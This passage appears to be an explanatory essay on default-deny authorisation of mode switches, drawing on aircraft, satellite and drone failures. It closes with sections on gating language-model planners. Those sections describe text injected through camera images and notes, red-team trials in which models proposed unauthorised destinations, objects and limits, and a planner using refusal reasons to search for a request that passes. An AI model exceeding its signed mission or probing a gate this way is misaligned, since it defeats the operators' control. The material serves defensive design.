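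A default-deny table of transitions would have allowed the copilot to unlock the feather, because unlocking during the climb was a normal part of the flight. A guard requiring Mach 1.4 would have blocked the action, but that requirement was written only in the test card, the pilots' handbook and the checklists. Virgin Galactic later added an electromechanical device that stops the locks from moving at the wrong time. Because a feather that stays locked is also dangerous, the device leaves the handle free if it fails, and the crew can override it.

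### Second approvals

The NTSB also suggests a simpler protection, a challenge and response in which one pilot calls for the unlocking and the other confirms the speed before anyone touches the handle. On the accident flight the copilot called out Mach 0.8 correctly and then unlocked the feather without this exchange. The method would have made the pilot a second check, but not a fully independent one, because both men were under time pressure in a vibrating cockpit. Virgin Galactic later adopted it for all safety-critical crew actions.

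When an operator has minutes instead of seconds, two people can formally approve a command. SPARTA requires this for spacecraft commands with unrecoverable consequences. The spacecraft must verify two independent cryptographic approvals before it acts, so one stolen key or one disloyal employee is not enough to issue such a command. It must also record both approvers, the command, the time and the outcome.

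A second approval no longer protects the system if both signing keys are on the same laptop, or if colleagues share a password to save time. A program that holds both keys can request and approve a mode switch by itself.

An approver who has seen hundreds of correct requests may also stop reading them. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is a mistake and a careful approver catches 9 mistakes in 10, so 1 request in 10,000 is a mistake that gets through. If the approver reads only a tenth of the requests and approves the rest unread, that rate rises to about 1 in 1,100, hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 with no approver.

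The drone's engineers can reduce this habit by rarely asking for a second approval. UPDATE is a good candidate because it happens a few times a year, on the ground, with no hurry. The second person should see the drone's reported state and the fingerprint of the new firmware on his own screen, taken directly from the drone. If he sees only the first person's description, he will approve a wrong file whenever that description is wrong. LAND should need no second approval, because the second person may be away from his desk when the battery runs low.

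## What happens after a refusal

If nobody approves an UPDATE, the drone stays on the workbench with its old firmware and the technician can try again the next day. Fabio Massacci's main objection to default-deny is that a drone that needs to land cannot wait like that.

### Massacci's objection

Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* (2019), breaks the reasoning behind Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults into steps:

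1. A user without access is in a safe state.
2. If a system works by granting permissions, a user whose request fails is back to having no access.
3. A failed request therefore leaves the system in a safe state.

He argues that the first step assumes, without saying so, that people use the system to obtain information. Suppose Alice is reading one file and asks for another. If the system refuses, she can still read the first file and has lost nothing. Almost all the examples in Saltzer and Schroeder's general principles concern access to information. In the only example about writing data, users enter and change their own data.

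Users of software that controls heaters, cars and aircraft typically ask to change what the machine is already doing. If the software refuses, the machine carries on as before, and the user may have lost control of it even though its state passes the software's own tests. Massacci concludes that "deny control" may not be a safe state. He does not say when to refuse and when to accept, and he points out that the official guidance does not either. In its catalogue of security measures, the US Department of Homeland Security tells organisations to choose whether a control system fails open or closed, but does not explain how to choose. Massacci also warns that accepting commands can be dangerous. Letting a pilot on the ground take over any aircraft in trouble would be useful, but terrorists might gain the same power.

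Massacci's first example comes from Lappeenranta in Finland, where attackers flooded the internet connection of a heating system with traffic. By his account, the attack only stopped the heaters from contacting their remote server, but they kept rebooting to restore the connection until the heating shut down. Residents spent a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and reconnected it behind a firewall. The case is evidence of a badly designed response to a fault, since the system did not refuse anyone's command. Massacci uses it to ask what would have happened if the heaters had also rejected the manual restart.

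### What the 737 MAX pilots could and could not override

His second example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft had MCAS, an automatic function that tilts the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicates that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle.

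According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), MCAS on the Lion Air flight relied on a single faulty sensor for its data, and Boeing had not told pilots about the system. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators also listed design errors and a lack of information about handling failures among the causes.

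Massacci writes that the Ethiopian pilots tried to obtain administrative privileges over the software at 05:43:11 Universal Time and that the software denied them nine seconds later. He relied on the preliminary accident report, and later accounts do not support this description. According to Aviation Safety Network, about three minutes earlier the captain had fully counteracted the second MCAS command with the electric trim, which moves the tailplane, although the aircraft was still out of balance. The next MCAS command did not move the tailplane, which suggests that the crew had turned off the tailplane's electric power with the cut-out switches and that their override had worked.

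The override also disabled the pilots' own electrical control of the tailplane, so they could move it only by turning a wheel by hand. On earlier 737s one of the two switches cut off only the automatic commands, but on the MAX, as *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* explains, either switch cut off all electrical control. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* reports the French investigators' view that the forces on the wheel and the control column became unmanageable because the captain did not reduce thrust and the crew had used the electric trim too little.

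At 05:43:11 the pilots made two short nose-up inputs with the electric trim, which was working again, presumably because somebody had switched the power back on. At 05:43:20 MCAS pushed the nose down again. Aviation Safety Network reports that the pilots' trim inputs stopped at about the same tailplane position each time, for unknown reasons. MCAS, acting on false data, was commanding the same tailplane as the pilots, but no program had considered and refused a request from them.

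A default-deny rule for modes would not have prevented either crash, because MCAS was part of the certified design and the check on its activation relied on a wrong sensor reading. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the official finding, which attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by erroneous sensor data and lists reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor. The NTSB disputes the Ethiopian explanation of why the sensor failed and thinks it most likely hit a bird, but agrees that the false values triggered MCAS.

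Boeing changed the software so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, responds only once to an erroneous reading, and never pushes further than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots therefore depend less on an override.

### Lufthansa 2904: brakes that waited for the wheels

Lufthansa flight 2904 is a better test of the objection, because its software did hold back a command that the pilots needed. On 14 September 1993 the Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

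The aircraft had three ways of slowing down, and each had its own conditions:

- Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. They would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
- Reverse thrust required both shock absorbers to be compressed. Compressing one took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.
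- The wheel brakes normally worked only once the wheels on both sides had reached 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

The pilots came in about 20 knots faster than normal because of reported wind shear, and they had a strong tailwind. They banked right against the crosswind, so the right wheels touched down well before the left.

| Seconds after the right wheels touched | Metres from the start of the runway | Event |
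|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right wheels touch the runway |
| 4 | 1,113 | Pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left wheels touch, and both shock absorbers are compressed |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 13 | 1,830 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reverse thrust reaches full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The spoilers' alternative condition, based on wheel speed, did not help. The University of Bielefeld explains that the aircraft's excess speed kept much of its weight on its wings, and that the tyres skated over the water on the flooded runway instead of spinning up. As a result, neither the weight on the wheels nor their speed indicated that the aircraft had landed.

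The delay probably mattered. When the pilot selected reverse thrust, the aircraft was moving at about 84 m/s. Its average deceleration over the whole landing roll was 2.1 m/s². Slowing at that rate from that point, it would have needed 84² / (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,700 metres to stop, which would have taken it to about the end of the runway. This rough estimate ignores the time that spoilers and reversers take to act, but the embankment was 90 metres beyond the runway's end. The investigators still gave the crew's decisions as the cause, since the pilots could have abandoned the landing, and treated the design of the braking systems as an influence on the crew's actions.

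Default-deny and default-allow would have had the same result at Warsaw, because using spoilers and reverse thrust after touchdown was a certified action. The guard was false when the aircraft was on the ground, the opposite of the error on Mars Polar Lander. The accident also supports Massacci's main point, because "no change" left a jet moving down a wet runway at more than 150 knots.

### Weighing a refusal against an acceptance

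The guard at Warsaw had a good reason to be strict. Reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft, as it did a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991. To decide how strict a guard should be, engineers can compare the two mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a request is bad, *A* the loss from accepting a bad request and *R* the loss from refusing a good one. Accepting costs *pA* on average and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*R*, so the gate should refuse when

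*pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*.

This applies the earlier threshold for choosing between the two defaults to a single request and counts the missed benefit as a loss. Suppose 1 request in 100 is bad, accepting a bad request loses 100 units, and refusing a good one loses 1 unit. The average loss is then 1.00 from accepting and 0.99 from refusing, so refusing is slightly better. If the request is for an emergency landing and refusing a good one loses 50 units, the average loss from accepting is still 1.00 but the average loss from refusing rises to 49.5, so the gate should accept.

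The break-even chance, *R* / (*A* + *R*), is about 1 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second, so a gate should refuse the emergency landing only if the request has at least a one-in-three chance of being bad. Engineers rarely know *p* well, but they can often tell whether it is closer to 1 per cent or 33.

The formula assumes that refusing a bad request does no harm, which is roughly true of a drone hovering on a full battery. With three minutes of battery left, a drone that stays in HOLD will fall instead of making a controlled descent. Engineers should therefore estimate the harm of staying in the current mode, as they would for any other choice. That harm also changes with time. If the system wrongly refuses a landing at 60 per cent charge, the pilot has to press the button again, but at 3 per cent the drone may crash.

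The loss from accepting the command can also change. Extending the spoilers at 300 feet could kill everyone on board, but extending them at 2 feet would cause a hard landing. At Warsaw, between the right wheels touching down and the left, the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read zero except for one reading of 2 feet. A guard that accepted one compressed shock absorber together with a height below, say, 5 feet would have let the spoilers extend several seconds earlier. The guard would still have to require the compressed absorber because a faulty altimeter can read zero at any height.

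The rule works less well against attackers, because they can adapt to it. If the drone accepts unsigned landing requests whenever its battery is low, an attacker can wait until then and land it in the river. A value of *p* measured during normal operation would not account for such attacks.

### Authorising the way out in advance

Switching to default-allow would not answer Massacci's objection. A default-allow gate would accept a LAND command that no rule covers, but it would also accept an UPDATE command that no rule covers at 40 metres. Engineers can instead refuse requests for new authority, such as a new mode or a higher speed limit, and authorise in advance a small set of commands that move the system towards safety. LAND has to be in that set before the first flight.

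The backup table of ten transitions, which the drone uses when its main gate crashes, already does much of this. The engineers can check whether the set is complete by going through the possible failures and asking which modes would still work. Suppose HOLD, like the equivalent mode in PX4, needs a reliable global position, and a downward camera still gives a local position when the satellite signal is lost.

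| What has failed | HOLD | RETURN | LAND | MANUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radio control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Satellite position and radio control | No | No | Yes | No |
| Every position estimate | No | No | No | Yes |
| Every position estimate and radio control | No | No | No | No |

The third row shows a mistake in the list of 14 certified transitions. LAND is the only usable mode left for a drone flying a route, but the list does not permit switching from MISSION to LAND. Crews normally reach LAND through HOLD or RETURN, but neither works without a satellite position. The engineers therefore need to certify direct transitions to LAND from MISSION, MANUAL and OFFBOARD, which brings the list to 17. In the last row the drone has no usable mode, so they also need something like PX4's plain descent.

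Switching to a safer mode can still do harm if the wrong person requests it. Engineers can allow more requesters to trigger a transition if its worst result is tolerable. An unwanted HOLD usually leads to a few minutes of inspection, but an unwanted LAND can result in the loss of the drone, so LAND should still require a genuine requester whenever there is time to check.

### A trusted controller that takes over

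The table covers failures that the drone can detect, but a steering program can also fly badly while every sensor works. The Simplex architecture replaces any command it refuses. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two controllers so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. She traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

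A complex controller operates the machine in normal use, although nobody has proved that it is safe. A simpler, trusted controller is available as a backup, and engineers work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. A monitor compares the machine's state with that region and switches control to the backup before the machine leaves it.

Suppose the drone is in OFFBOARD, flying towards a bridge pier at speed *v*. The trusted controller takes *t* seconds to respond and can brake at *a* metres a second squared, so the drone needs *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) metres to stop. If *t* is 0.5 and *a* is 2, it needs 2 metres at 2 metres a second and 20 metres at 8 metres a second. The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller before the distance to the pier falls below this stopping distance.

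If the system switches to the trusted controller much earlier than necessary, it will keep interrupting inspections that were going well. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) addresses the trade-off between switching too early and too late by calculating, while the machine is running, which states it could reach next. The design relies on verified switching logic as well as a verified safety controller, because even a correct safety controller can't prevent harm if the system switches to it too late.

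Physical damage can make the recoverable region wrong. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that a physical failure can change how the machine moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. If a chipped propeller halves the drone's braking to 1 metre per second squared, the drone needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. A monitor that still switches 2 metres from the pier would let the drone hit it at about 1.4 metres per second.

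An attacker who controls the steering program may also try to disable the monitor. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a variant that runs the ordinary software and the trusted control software in separate environments on one processor, so that the trusted software can monitor the rest and respond to security violations.

Makers of automated cars plan for a similar handover. If a car cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In some systems the car first asks the driver to take over, and in others it must reach that state by itself. The reduction in risk depends on where the car stops, since a hard shoulder is much safer than the fast lane of a motorway.

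Reaching a minimal risk condition can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, and staying there would have been safer, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

### Hitomi: a safe mode that spun the satellite apart

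Fallback modes need as much evidence as other modes but are rarely practised as much. Japan's X-ray satellite Hitomi, launched on 17 February 2016, broke up on 26 March after entering a fallback mode meant to protect it. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts the satellite's cost at $273 million.

The Japanese space agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (JAXA, 2016) reconstructs the sequence from telemetry and simulations. After a planned turn, the satellite was still, but its attitude software estimated that it was rotating at about 22 degrees an hour. Reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by spinning the other way, tried to correct for this and set the satellite rotating. The star tracker later measured the correct direction, but the software rejected any measurement that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree.

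The software also ignored the Sun sensor when it decided whether to enter safe hold, the mode that points the solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. The sensor covered a narrower angle than normal observations needed, so the designers feared that using it would cause unnecessary switches and interrupt the science. JAXA's analysis suggests that a Sun sensor with a wider view could have triggered a gentler safe hold that used the wheels and reset the faulty estimate. Instead, the wheels kept storing momentum for about six hours, until they reached their limit and the satellite switched to a safe hold that used thrusters.

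The settings for those thrusters were wrong. Operators had changed them on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom that altered its balance. The operator had to remove the minus signs from the numbers one software tool calculated before typing them into a second tool, but was doing this for the first time and did not know about that step.

In JAXA's simplified example, the satellite needs a push of 100 units in the negative direction around one axis. With correct settings, the calculation gives the four thrusters firing times of 0, 100, 0 and 100. With the minus signs left in, it gives 0, −100, 0 and −100. To save fuel, the software then subtracts the smallest value from all four, which gives 100, 0, 100 and 0. The wrong pair of thrusters fires, which speeds up the rotation instead of slowing it. Hitomi spun faster until its solar panels and boom broke off.

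The mistake went undetected for 27 days. The support company had not run the new settings through its simulator, because the operator who asked a colleague to do the run did not make clear that it was needed to check the settings. JAXA did not confirm the check before ordering the upload, and neither organisation had defined a process for confirming such results.

Default-deny for modes would have allowed the switch, since any allowlist for a satellite includes its safe mode. The authorisation that failed was for the upload of new thruster settings. A rule that refused new settings without a simulator result would have caused little disruption on 28 February, when the satellite was healthy and the operators could have run the simulation. Applying the same check at the switch on 26 March would have left the satellite turning slowly with its wheels at their limit and no other way to control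 itself. That might still have been better than what happened, but it would have been a poor plan. Engineers should therefore check fallback modes strictly before they are needed, when a refusal does little harm, and set few conditions on entering them.

The fingerprint that the inspection drone compares before arming should therefore cover the settings of RETURN and LAND as well as the program. Both modes also need retesting after any change to the drone's weight, because a heavier camera lengthens the stopping distance, as a chipped propeller does.

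### Emergency overrides

Even a well-tested gate will sometimes refuse a request that somebody urgently needs, so an emergency override lets a person bypass a guard. For the drone, the most useful override is for the motor stop, which the guard wrongly refuses when the drone has landed in tall grass.

Engineers can require two independent actions over separate links to override a refusal. The pilot, who can see the drone, holds down a switch on the radio control while the operator confirms the stop at the ground station. Like the arming step described earlier, the permission covers one transition and soon expires. The log also records the condition the two people overrode and the sensor readings at the time.

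Such a procedure takes several seconds, which limits where it can help. The crew at Warsaw had no override for the spoilers and reversers, and the guard became true only 5 seconds after they requested reverse thrust. To use an override, the pilots would have had to work out why the aircraft was not braking and complete two actions in that time. Better guards help more than overrides when the delay is that short.

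Like second approvals, overrides can become routine. Suppose the gate refuses 102 requests a year, 100 of them wrongly. A crew that overrides every refusal will be right 98 per cent of the time, so it has little reason to look for the two correct refusals. If the drone lands on grass every day, the override will soon be a normal step in the landing.

A cap on the number of overrides would be dangerous, because an emergency might come after the crew had used the last one. The engineers can instead review every entry in the log and treat repeated overrides of the same condition as a fault in the guard. For landings on grass, they could raise the distance limit or add a sensor that works there.

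The override should not work on the 12 in-flight transitions to CALIBRATE and UPDATE. No emergency in the air calls for either mode, so *R* is zero in the expected-loss rule, and the gate should refuse these requests however small the chance that they are bad.

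## Mode commands proposed by language models

Most of the drone's requesters are limited to a short list of requests. The battery failsafe, for example, is programmed to request only RETURN or LAND. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can turn an ordinary instruction into a plan, has no such list. If an operator types, "Photograph the cracks on the north pier and come back," the model's reply could name any mode, a setting to change, or a mode that does not exist.

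The model also receives text from signs in camera images, transcribed speech, web pages and stored notes in the same form as the operator's instruction, and any of it can change the plan.

The operator also did not say how close to fly, whether to keep pictures of people on the towpath, or what to do if the ground station announces new firmware. A language model tends to fill such gaps with something plausible instead of asking. Installing updates is usually good advice, so the model might put UPDATE between the photographs and the flight home, in effect treating the command as permitted because the operator did not forbid it.

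A default-deny gate refuses UPDATE in flight, whether a person or a language model proposes it, but it gives less protection against a plausible but unsafe value in a command it permits. If the allowlist entry for OFFBOARD sets no minimum distance from the pier and the model proposes half a metre, the gate accepts the command even though no person chose that distance.

### A signed mission

In AuthGuard-R, the system that Chepuri and Srivastava designed for robots, the model can propose any action but cannot grant itself permission. Only an authenticated person or service can sign the mission that defines what the robot may do.

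The signature covers a structured record, not the operator's sentence. The record lists the robot, the issuer, the allowed actions, objects, places and limits, the conditions on the robot's state, the expiry time and the rules for extra approvals. It also contains a nonce, a value unique to the mission, so that the robot can refuse a finished mission if somebody sends it again. The robot has to remember which missions it has finished, and restoring an old backup could make one of them look active.

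Let Π(*s*, *t*) be the set of actions that the mission allows in state *s* at time *t*. The gate accepts an action *a* only if it is in that set, which means that it passes every check:

Auth(*a*, *s*, *t*) = *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₘ

The model's text does not appear in the definition of Π, so nothing the model writes can enlarge the set.

The paper sets a longer version of its delivery example in a hospital, where the robot has to carry medicine from the pharmacy to Station 101 before 14:30. A notice on the way redirects packages to Station 103. The time of the request below is invented.

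| Check | Signed mission | Model's proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | This delivery robot | This delivery robot | Pass |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Pass |
| Action | Drive and carry | Drive and carry | Pass |
| Object | Medicine package 1 | Medicine package 1 | Pass |
| Route | Public corridor | Public corridor | Pass |
| Sensors | Obstacle sensors | Obstacle sensors | Pass |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | Fail |

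The separate safety gate would not block the delivery, because the corridor is clear and the robot is moving slowly. A gate that averaged the seven results and accepted anything above 80 per cent would also allow it, since six out of seven is 86 per cent. AuthGuard-R requires every check to pass, so one failure stops the delivery.

AuthGuard-R labels each value with its source, and the label determines what the value can change. An operator can change the destination, but text from the camera can only describe the surroundings. The notice that Station 101 has closed may be genuine. If it is, the operator has to sign a new version of the mission before the gate accepts the trip to Station 103, and the medicine waits in the corridor until then.

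A language model can also fill gaps earlier, while someone is writing the mission. In AuthGuard-R, a language model drafts the record from the operator's sentence, a fixed program checks its format, and the operator confirms it. The operator cannot sign "bring the package to the office" until the record identifies one package and one office. "Inspect the room" does not specify whether the robot may record, store or transmit pictures. A model could fill that gap with "recording allowed", and an operator who signed without reading would authorise recording based on the model's guess. The paper recommends a compact display that highlights permissions affecting privacy or physical risk. As with second approvals, a long run of correct drafts will make operators less likely to read the display.

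### Failures and emergencies

Before the gate can check a proposal, a converter has to turn the model's output into a standard action. The converter must not fill gaps by guessing, for example by replacing an unknown object with the nearest one. The gate rejects actions with missing fields, and it rejects any action if the state data are stale, the record of finished missions is unreadable or the checking program fails. Chepuri and Srivastava add that a controller must not fall back to running the model's raw command if the authorisation program crashes.

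AuthGuard-R has a separate policy with narrow conditions for a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. These actions serve the same purpose as the drone's pre-authorised switches to HOLD, RETURN and LAND.

Emergency moves are harder to protect when the planner reads untrusted text, because a false report of an emergency may lead the model to request one. The paper lists false warnings that keep a robot stopped among the attacks it considers, but they are not among the six kinds it tried on live models. The conditions on emergency moves should therefore depend on trusted instruments, which for the drone means the battery monitor's reading rather than text reporting a low battery.

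In an early test, the gate wrongly accepted a return to base because the mission did not include the intended low-battery requirement. Default-deny did not prevent this, since returning to base was on the list of permitted commands. After the researchers added the requirement, the gate refused the same action.

### What the 109 refusals show

The 240 attack trials used two small models released before 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Each model had 120 trials, 20 for each kind of deviation from the mission. The table shows the number of trials in which the model proposed an unauthorised action.

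| Deviation | Claude Haiku 4.5 (of 20) | Qwen2.5 7B (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| A different goal, such as another destination | 1 | 16 |
| A different object | 17 | 12 |
| A wider area | 0 | 18 |
| A higher numerical limit | 3 | 20 |
| Unsigned text treated as a mission update | 2 | 20 |
| A tool, sensor or other capability that the mission did not grant | 0 | 0 |
| All six kinds (of 120) | 23 | 86 |

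Qwen proposed unauthorised actions almost four times as often as Claude. Switching planners could therefore greatly change the number of unauthorised requests that reach the gate. Claude resisted most of the attacks but failed in 17 of 20 trials with object attacks, so a test without them would have made it look much safer.

The action in the capability row is the closest to a mode switch, and neither model proposed such an action in 40 trials. The gate therefore never had to refuse one from a live model, though it did refuse one the researchers wrote by hand. The trials are weak evidence of how often a planner would request a mode like UPDATE.

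The gate, a program that compares actions with a list, refused all 109 unauthorised actions. This was expected, because the researchers counted an action as unauthorised if it changed a protected field of the mission, and the gate compares those same fields. The result is therefore good evidence that the program worked as intended on these inputs.

As the return to base showed, this result is not evidence that a mission contains the right conditions. It also does not test the converter, which could map two different commands to the same standard action, or the robot's estimate of its location. If the positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, a correct gate will approve a delivery to the wrong room. This error could not occur in the trials because no robot moved, even in a simulator.

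There is less evidence on wrong refusals. The gate accepted all seven legitimate requests that the researchers wrote by hand, but the 240 live trials were all attacks, so they don't measure how often it refuses ordinary work. Even if the seven were a random sample of real requests, a gate that wrongly refused 35 per cent of such requests would accept all seven about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Real requests are also likely to be messier than examples written for a test.

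### When no rule matches

An operational design domain with nothing specified allows nothing in ASAM's restrictive mode and everything in its permissive mode. Depending on how its check is worded, a gate can likewise allow only the actions on a list or allow any action that doesn't break a listed rule.

In his May 2026 review of run-time authorisation for robots and vehicles, Or defines constraints in the second way. An action satisfies a constraint when a function of the action and the state is zero or less, so a mode without constraints excludes no actions. He also requires separate checks, including whether the action suits the place and the task and whether the data about the surroundings are reliable. The system authorises an action only if every required check passes. How it treats an unmentioned mode therefore depends on whether the check on place and task is a list of permissions.

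Two other designs are for software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate for actions such as issuing refunds or changing cloud servers. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a system should approve one exact action and let the agent use that approval once.

| Design | No rule covers the action | Information is missing | Tests reported |
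|---|---|---|---|
| Chepuri and Srivastava | Refuses | Refuses or asks | 240 attack trials, 11 hand-written attacks, 7 legitimate requests |
| Fatmi | Refuses | May fill in a default value; refuses if the policy or the system's state is unavailable | Speed, bypass and failure tests on one computer |
| Wu and colleagues | Refuses unless the root policy permits it | Refuses; filling in a value creates a new request | 49 fixed checks and 200 trials with competing requests |
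| Or | Depends on how the rules are written | Blocks, modifies, falls back or asks a person | None, as it is a literature review |

The root policy in Wu and colleagues' design contains rules that day-to-day operational policies cannot weaken. In their example, the root policy allows transfers of up to 10,000 units of a digital currency and the operational policy allows up to 9,000, so the system refuses a transfer of 9,500. An empty operational policy refuses nothing, so the design is default-deny only if the root policy is. For the drone, the 17 certified transitions could form the root policy, and a site manager could then remove transitions for the day but not add any.

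Each approval covers a single request with every value filled in. If a supervisor approves OFFBOARD at 1 metre a second and the model then plans for 2, the model needs a new approval. The system checks the conditions again when the model uses the approval, and the recorded context must be identical to the one approved. A drone's exact height changes continually, so a record of "24.7 metres" would stop matching almost at once. The drone's engineers would instead have to record whether it is above 10 metres.

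Faramesh's converter reduces a model's differently worded requests for the same action to one standard action before any rule applies, as it does with three requests to deploy a payment service. On the drone, "land", "descend to the ground" and a mode number could all become LAND. If the converter missed one of these phrasings, a default-deny gate would refuse an emergency landing, whereas a denylist would let through any phrasing of UPDATE that the converter missed.

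The converter also fills in missing values with defaults. An engineer can review a default in advance, unlike a model's guess, but whoever chose it did not know about the particular flight. When the missing value is a speed near a bridge pier, AuthGuard-R's refusal is safer than a default.

Faramesh also has a "shadow mode", which records the gate's decisions without enforcing them. This is useful for testing new rules in a simulator, but in flight it would be default-allow with logging.

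### What the software tests measured

On one Apple M1 computer, Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to reach a decision, and 95 per cent of decisions took less than 9.61 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a mode switch. All 200 tests of timeouts and the emergency cut-off ended in a refusal or a wait for approval, and none of the listed attempts to bypass the gate succeeded.

One of Fatmi's figures does not fit with that. He reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, defining coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts in which an action ran without a valid approval, so about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without one. He attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but this does not explain how any of those actions ran. A drone company would need to know that before relying on such a gate. Fatmi works for the laboratory that makes Faramesh,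 so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Wu and colleagues, who all work for the same security company, tested only financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same approval simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a cancellation competed with an attempt to use the approval, and every trial ended in a permitted state. These tests are relevant to the drone's problem of overlapping mode changes, but the drone, unlike a payment record, keeps moving while the software decides.

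Or proposes measurements that suit moving machines better. One is the false block rate, the share of valid actions that the gate interrupts. Another counts an intervention against an invalid action only if it comes before the machine is physically committed to that action. The 109 refusals can't be scored on this measure because the trials involved no motion.

He also cites RoboGuard, a system that checks a robot's plans against safety rules for its surroundings. In its developers' tests, it cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. Judging whether a plan is safe in a particular place is harder than comparing two destinations, which may be why some unsafe plans were still executed.

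### The planner as a separate requester

The drone's table of transitions has a column for the requester. The engineers should list the language model there under its own name and give it its own key. If the model sends commands through the operator's login, the gate will allow it to do everything the operator may do.

The planner needs only a few entries. It could request HOLD to MISSION for a route in the signed mission, and MISSION to HOLD or RETURN at any time. A move to OFFBOARD would need a supervisor's approval. The planner would have no entry for LAND to HOLD, which only the pilot could request. If the battery runs low, the failsafe itself requests RETURN or LAND, so the drone does not depend on the model to detect a low battery.

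A sequence of permitted steps can still have a result that nobody intended. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that every action in a plan is authorised if each one passes the gate, but this does not make the sequence acceptable. The drone's operators did not permit a direct switch from MISSION to OFFBOARD, then found that the drone could still reach OFFBOARD through HOLD. A planner that tries alternatives after a refusal may find such a route sooner than a person would. AuthGuard-R can limit this because a mission's permissions can depend on what has already happened. For example, the drone's mission could permit OFFBOARD only once, and only beside the north pier.

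When the gate refuses a command, an operator benefits from a detailed reason, such as "refused: height 9 metres, minimum 10". A planner could use the same message to climb a metre and repeat the request, which is harmless here. But a planner misled by planted text could use detailed reasons to search for a request that passes. Chepuri and Srivastava note that reason codes may leak information in this way, and they withheld the detailed codes from the models in their trials. The drone could send the full reason to the operator and tell the planner only that the gate refused the request and which modes remain available.
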